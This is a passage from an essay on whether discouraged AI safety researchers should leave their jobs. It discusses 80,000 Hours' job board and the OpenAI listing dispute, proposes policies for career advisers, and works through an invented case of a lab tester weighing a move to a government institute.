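It also advises lab employees to be ready to quit by keeping savings and friends that don't depend on the company, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still change jobs. It tells them to watch for changes in their role, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other work to people who applied for safety jobs. This is good advice for someone who comes to distrust their employer, but less helpful to someone who thinks nobody's work will succeed.

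In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the organisation thought AI now needed everyone who could help. About 88% of the board's users were already clicking only or mostly on AI jobs. An experienced researcher who wants to leave AI for one of those causes now has to look elsewhere, though the board links to three other boards that list such jobs.

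In an October newsletter from 80,000 Hours (2026), its podcast host Rob Wiblin told lab employees to reassess whether their project was their best chance to delay AI that improves itself, or to stop it from going disastrously wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. In November, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he urged them to object loudly to what their companies do wrong, and sometimes to quit and speak in public.

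At the end of that month Rodriguez, in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, asked people outside the field to plan a move into it within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks most people may have only a year left to make a difference. If so, someone who needs three months to switch would have nine useful months, and waiting one more month would reduce the good they could do by over 10%. Leaving in a hurry is also risky, because a researcher who left, regretted it and came back could lose six months of that year to the two moves.

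Rodriguez tells her audience that the fight isn't hopeless and lists recent successes, such as a California law that makes the biggest AI companies report how they manage risks. She also admits that many people drop out once they see how much work the switch takes.

### The dispute over OpenAI's jobs

80,000 Hours had already faced complaints about recruiting for the labs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces an email to the organisation's staff objecting that the job board didn't warn applicants about OpenAI's risky behaviour. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (July 2024), Raemon argued at length for delisting the company. His evidence included OpenAI's broken promise to Leike's team and the agreements that had silenced former employees. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need to know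 the company well and keep their own judgement under pressure. He didn't expect a public job board to select for such people.

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. He had lost confidence in OpenAI too, and now listed only its information security and direct safety jobs. He argued that even if OpenAI's leaders were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models.

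Raemon asked how Barnes would recognise a job that OpenAI had merely labelled as safety work. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one alignment job on the board was mainly about making models more capable. Barnes didn't expect the team descriptions to be outright lies. He would consider dropping a team from the board if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI changed the team's stated goal to focus less on safety.

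Elizabeth, who had written about her friend's retreat into video games, argued that anyone suited to OpenAI's safety work had surely heard of the company, so listing it on the job board would mostly reassure people who were hesitating. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. Habryka thought 80,000 Hours should act more like a rating agency, and drafted a warning that compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to reduce the harm it does.

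OpenAI's jobs stayed on the board with a stronger warning. By 8 August Barnes had changed the note beside them to say that 80,000 Hours "posted" the jobs instead of "recommending" them. The note also mentioned concerns about doing harm and about OpenAI's HR practices. Raemon called the changes an improvement.

The critics were probably right that many readers take a listing as a recommendation, regardless of the note beside it. But Barnes's two conditions are also useful to employees, who can apply them to their own teams.

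### What people say they needed

In the discussion of *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a former alignment researcher wrote that he should have given up earlier. He would have liked explicit thresholds, such as "if you're less than Y, don't even try", though he wasn't sure he would have believed them. He also wanted more advice written for the reader's own benefit, like ordinary advice on earning good money and avoiding burnout. He now has a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning.

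Others in the same discussion thought thresholds did more harm than good. One of them had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when a senior member of the community told him, at a workshop in 2015, that he probably wasn't smart enough for alignment research. Other people encouraged him to continue, and two years later the senior member admitted the mistake. The former student recommends that people try the work, fail fast and then try something else.

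Suppose 100 newcomers include ten who would become good researchers, and an adviser judges each newcomer correctly 80% of the time. If she tells everyone she thinks unsuitable to give up, she spares 72 of the other 90 some frustrating years, but she also turns away two of the ten. If those ten would do nearly all the useful work, the field loses about a fifth of it. She might accept that loss if she cares mainly about the newcomers, but probably not if she cares mainly about the field. That supports the former researcher's complaint that most advice isn't written for the reader. A paid trial of a few weeks would give the adviser and the newcomer better information than a cutoff based on her judgment.

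Another person wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had spent months considering whether to leave because he couldn't tell whether his work was helpful or harmful. He stayed, partly because he expected that people who cared less about humanity would otherwise decide how AI turned out. He also thought it worth searching for reliable strategies even if he had only a 1% chance of finding any. This second reason holds only if a failed search does little harm.

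Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, starts from the same uncertainty. People who may be doing harm need to judge their work well, but those who push very hard towards a goal tend to find reasons to believe in it and have little time to question it. Schmied concludes that, other things being equal, they should try less hard. He doesn't say how much less, and allows that there may be stronger arguments for trying harder.

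One commenter pointed out that checking one's own judgement is also a way of trying hard, so perhaps people should only slow their rush in a fixed direction. Another suggested that a group can reason well even if its members are biased, as a court can with two partisan lawyers. Schmied doubted this, because nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. Someone who is losing hope could apply his argument by working less intensely for a few months before deciding whether to leave. She would get less done, but she would have time to find out whether her work is useful.

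A campaigner with PauseAI US wants people to pace themselves for an effort that will last years. Some of the group's recruits get frustrated with small protests and would rather make a video go viral. Others seem to tell themselves that they only have to keep going for three years, by which time they will have either succeeded or died. The campaigner prefers a strategy that takes three to six years and brings some benefits along the way.

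If Rodriguez is right about the deadline, most of those benefits will come too late. But pacing matters even over one year. Someone who works at full effort and collapses after five months does less than someone who works at 80% for all twelve, which equals 9.6 months of full effort.

### Three policies for an adviser

Telling everyone who has lost hope to leave AI safety would free some people from work that makes them miserable, and the advice is simple enough to put on a website. But it would also leave the field with only optimists. It would turn away people whose small chance of success is worth a great deal, along with some who are depressed and would feel more hopeful once they recovered.

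Marginal contribution is the right basis for comparing jobs, so a career adviser could tell people who have lost hope that hope is irrelevant. But losing hope can be evidence about that contribution. For example, a researcher may have lost hope because her managers stopped reading her reports. And if she can no longer make herself work, she will contribute little, even in a job where she could otherwise contribute a lot.

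Telling people to ignore their hopelessness also suits an adviser who wants recruits. 80,000 Hours reports that it has helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risk. Helping someone leave for good reasons would not add to that total. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of its biggest donors and also funds some of the groups she recommended. The advice may still be right, but a reader who wants to leave should expect it to favor staying.

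The third policy is to ask what the person has lost hope in. For example, Rosie Campbell and Miles Brundage both left OpenAI in 2024 and thought they could be more effective outside it, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. They needed a different place to work on the same problem, so advising them to give up on AI safety would have been wrong.

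Jacob Coxon left both Anthropic and the AI industry. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his view that the company was taking a "hubristic gamble". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't on track to find one, but was trying its best. Both men think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to leave.

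When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he planned to write and study poetry. In his farewell letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. An adviser couldn't tell from this whether he had lost hope in the company, the cause or neither, and would have to ask him.

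This policy takes more time, and the adviser has to know the field. It can also be biased towards recruitment. If someone doubts their method, the adviser suggests another method, and if they doubt their employer, another employer, so every answer leads to more work on AI safety. To avoid this, the adviser has to be willing to recommend leaving. The adviser should also disclose any personal gain from the person staying, and suggest talking to someone outside the field. With these precautions, the third policy is better than the others, because it is the only one that lets the adviser give different advice to Campbell and to someone whose work has no prospect of helping.

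### A case worked through

Ines has spent three years testing models at a frontier lab, and she asks an adviser whether to leave. The figures below are invented. They show how much the chance of catastrophe would change, in millionths, if Ines did each job for a year instead of the person likely to replace her in it.

The adviser first asks Ines about her mood. She still enjoys football and seeing her friends, and she was cheerful for years while expecting the field to fail, so depression probably isn't the cause. If she had lost interest in those too, she should see a doctor and put off any decision that would be hard to reverse.

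They then work out that Ines has lost hope in her influence on this company, because her managers have acted on her team's warnings before only one of the last four releases. She still gives humanity the same odds as she did two years ago.

If the managers always acted on her results, her work would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.8. They act one time in four, so she estimates her contribution at 0.2.

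Next she lists the ways she supports the company. She speaks at recruitment events, lobbyists cite her reports when they argue against stricter laws, and her tests make the models easier to sell. She estimates the combined harm at 0.3, with 0.1 of that from the recruitment events. She can refuse to speak at those, which would reduce the harm to 0.2 and bring her overall effect to zero.

A government institute could use the same skills, and she estimates that a full year there would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.4. If moving takes three months, her first year would lower it by 0.3. An ordinary software job wouldn't help with AI safety, but she might enjoy it more. The institute looks like the best option, so she applies there.

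She also sets a deadline of 30 June. If the institute offers her a job before then, she will take it. If it doesn't, her decision will depend on the lab's next release, in May. If her managers fix what her tests find, they will have acted on two of her five warnings, her overall effect will be 0.12, and she will stay another six months. If they ignore her again, her overall effect will be −0.04, and she will leave even if she has no other safety job. She gives a copy of the plan to a friend outside the company, who will notice if she tries to move the deadline.

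Changing one input at a time gives different answers:

| Change | Staying | First year at institute | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | Move to the institute |
| Managers act on three warnings in four | 0.4 | 0.3 | Stay |
| Her support for the lab does 0.5 of harm | −0.3 | 0.3 | Leave now, even without an offer |
| The institute can't hire foreigners | 0 | Not available | Whatever suits her, while she looks for other safety jobs |
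| Nine in ten chance that nobody's work matters | 0 | 0.03 | Institute, if a much smaller benefit is still worth it to her |

Becoming more pessimistic about humanity doesn't change which job is best for AI safety, but it makes the software job or another cause more attractive by comparison.

Ines's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The institute would still be the better choice in its first year if it were half as useful as she thinks, or if her tests were twice as useful. If she has made both mistakes, staying is better, 0.2 against 0.15.

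### When someone isn't free to leave

Ines may decide to leave and find that she can't afford to. Government institutes pay less than labs, and she may have a mortgage or relatives to support. If she lives in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Many government jobs are open only to citizens. She should therefore speak to an immigration lawyer before she sets a leaving date, and may need a signed offer before she resigns.

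Her shares give her a reason to delay. Suppose $100,000 worth will vest in four months. If she waited for them, she would lose four months of work at the institute, or about 0.13 in a million, but she could donate some of the money. She might reasonably wait once, but shares usually vest in instalments, so another batch will nearly always be a few months away. 80,000 Hours also warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a former lab employee who still has a financial stake in the company.

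She should also check what she will be allowed to say after she leaves. In 2024 OpenAI dropped its threat to take back departing critics' shares, but 80,000 Hours complained in November 2026 of "fresh clauses gagging staff" in the industry. If Elmore is right that a resignation achieves most through what the person says afterwards, promising to stay silent could remove much of the benefit of leaving.

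An employee who speaks up may not get to choose when she leaves. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin found the reasons the researchers reported weak, while OpenAI cited an unspecified breach of trust. Either way, Ines would be safer building up savings before objecting loudly, especially if her visa depends on her job.

People who leave can also lose friends and find it hard to get another job. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers at labs and non-profits often work with, live with and date one another, and a tight circle of donors funds many of the organisations. A former OpenAI employee recalled that staff avoided some projects because they didn't expect permission to publish them. Someone leaving a lab may therefore have less public work to show a new employer.

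Getting back in may be even harder for newcomers. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A trainee who gives up her place may not get another, whereas Ines could probably return after a year away.
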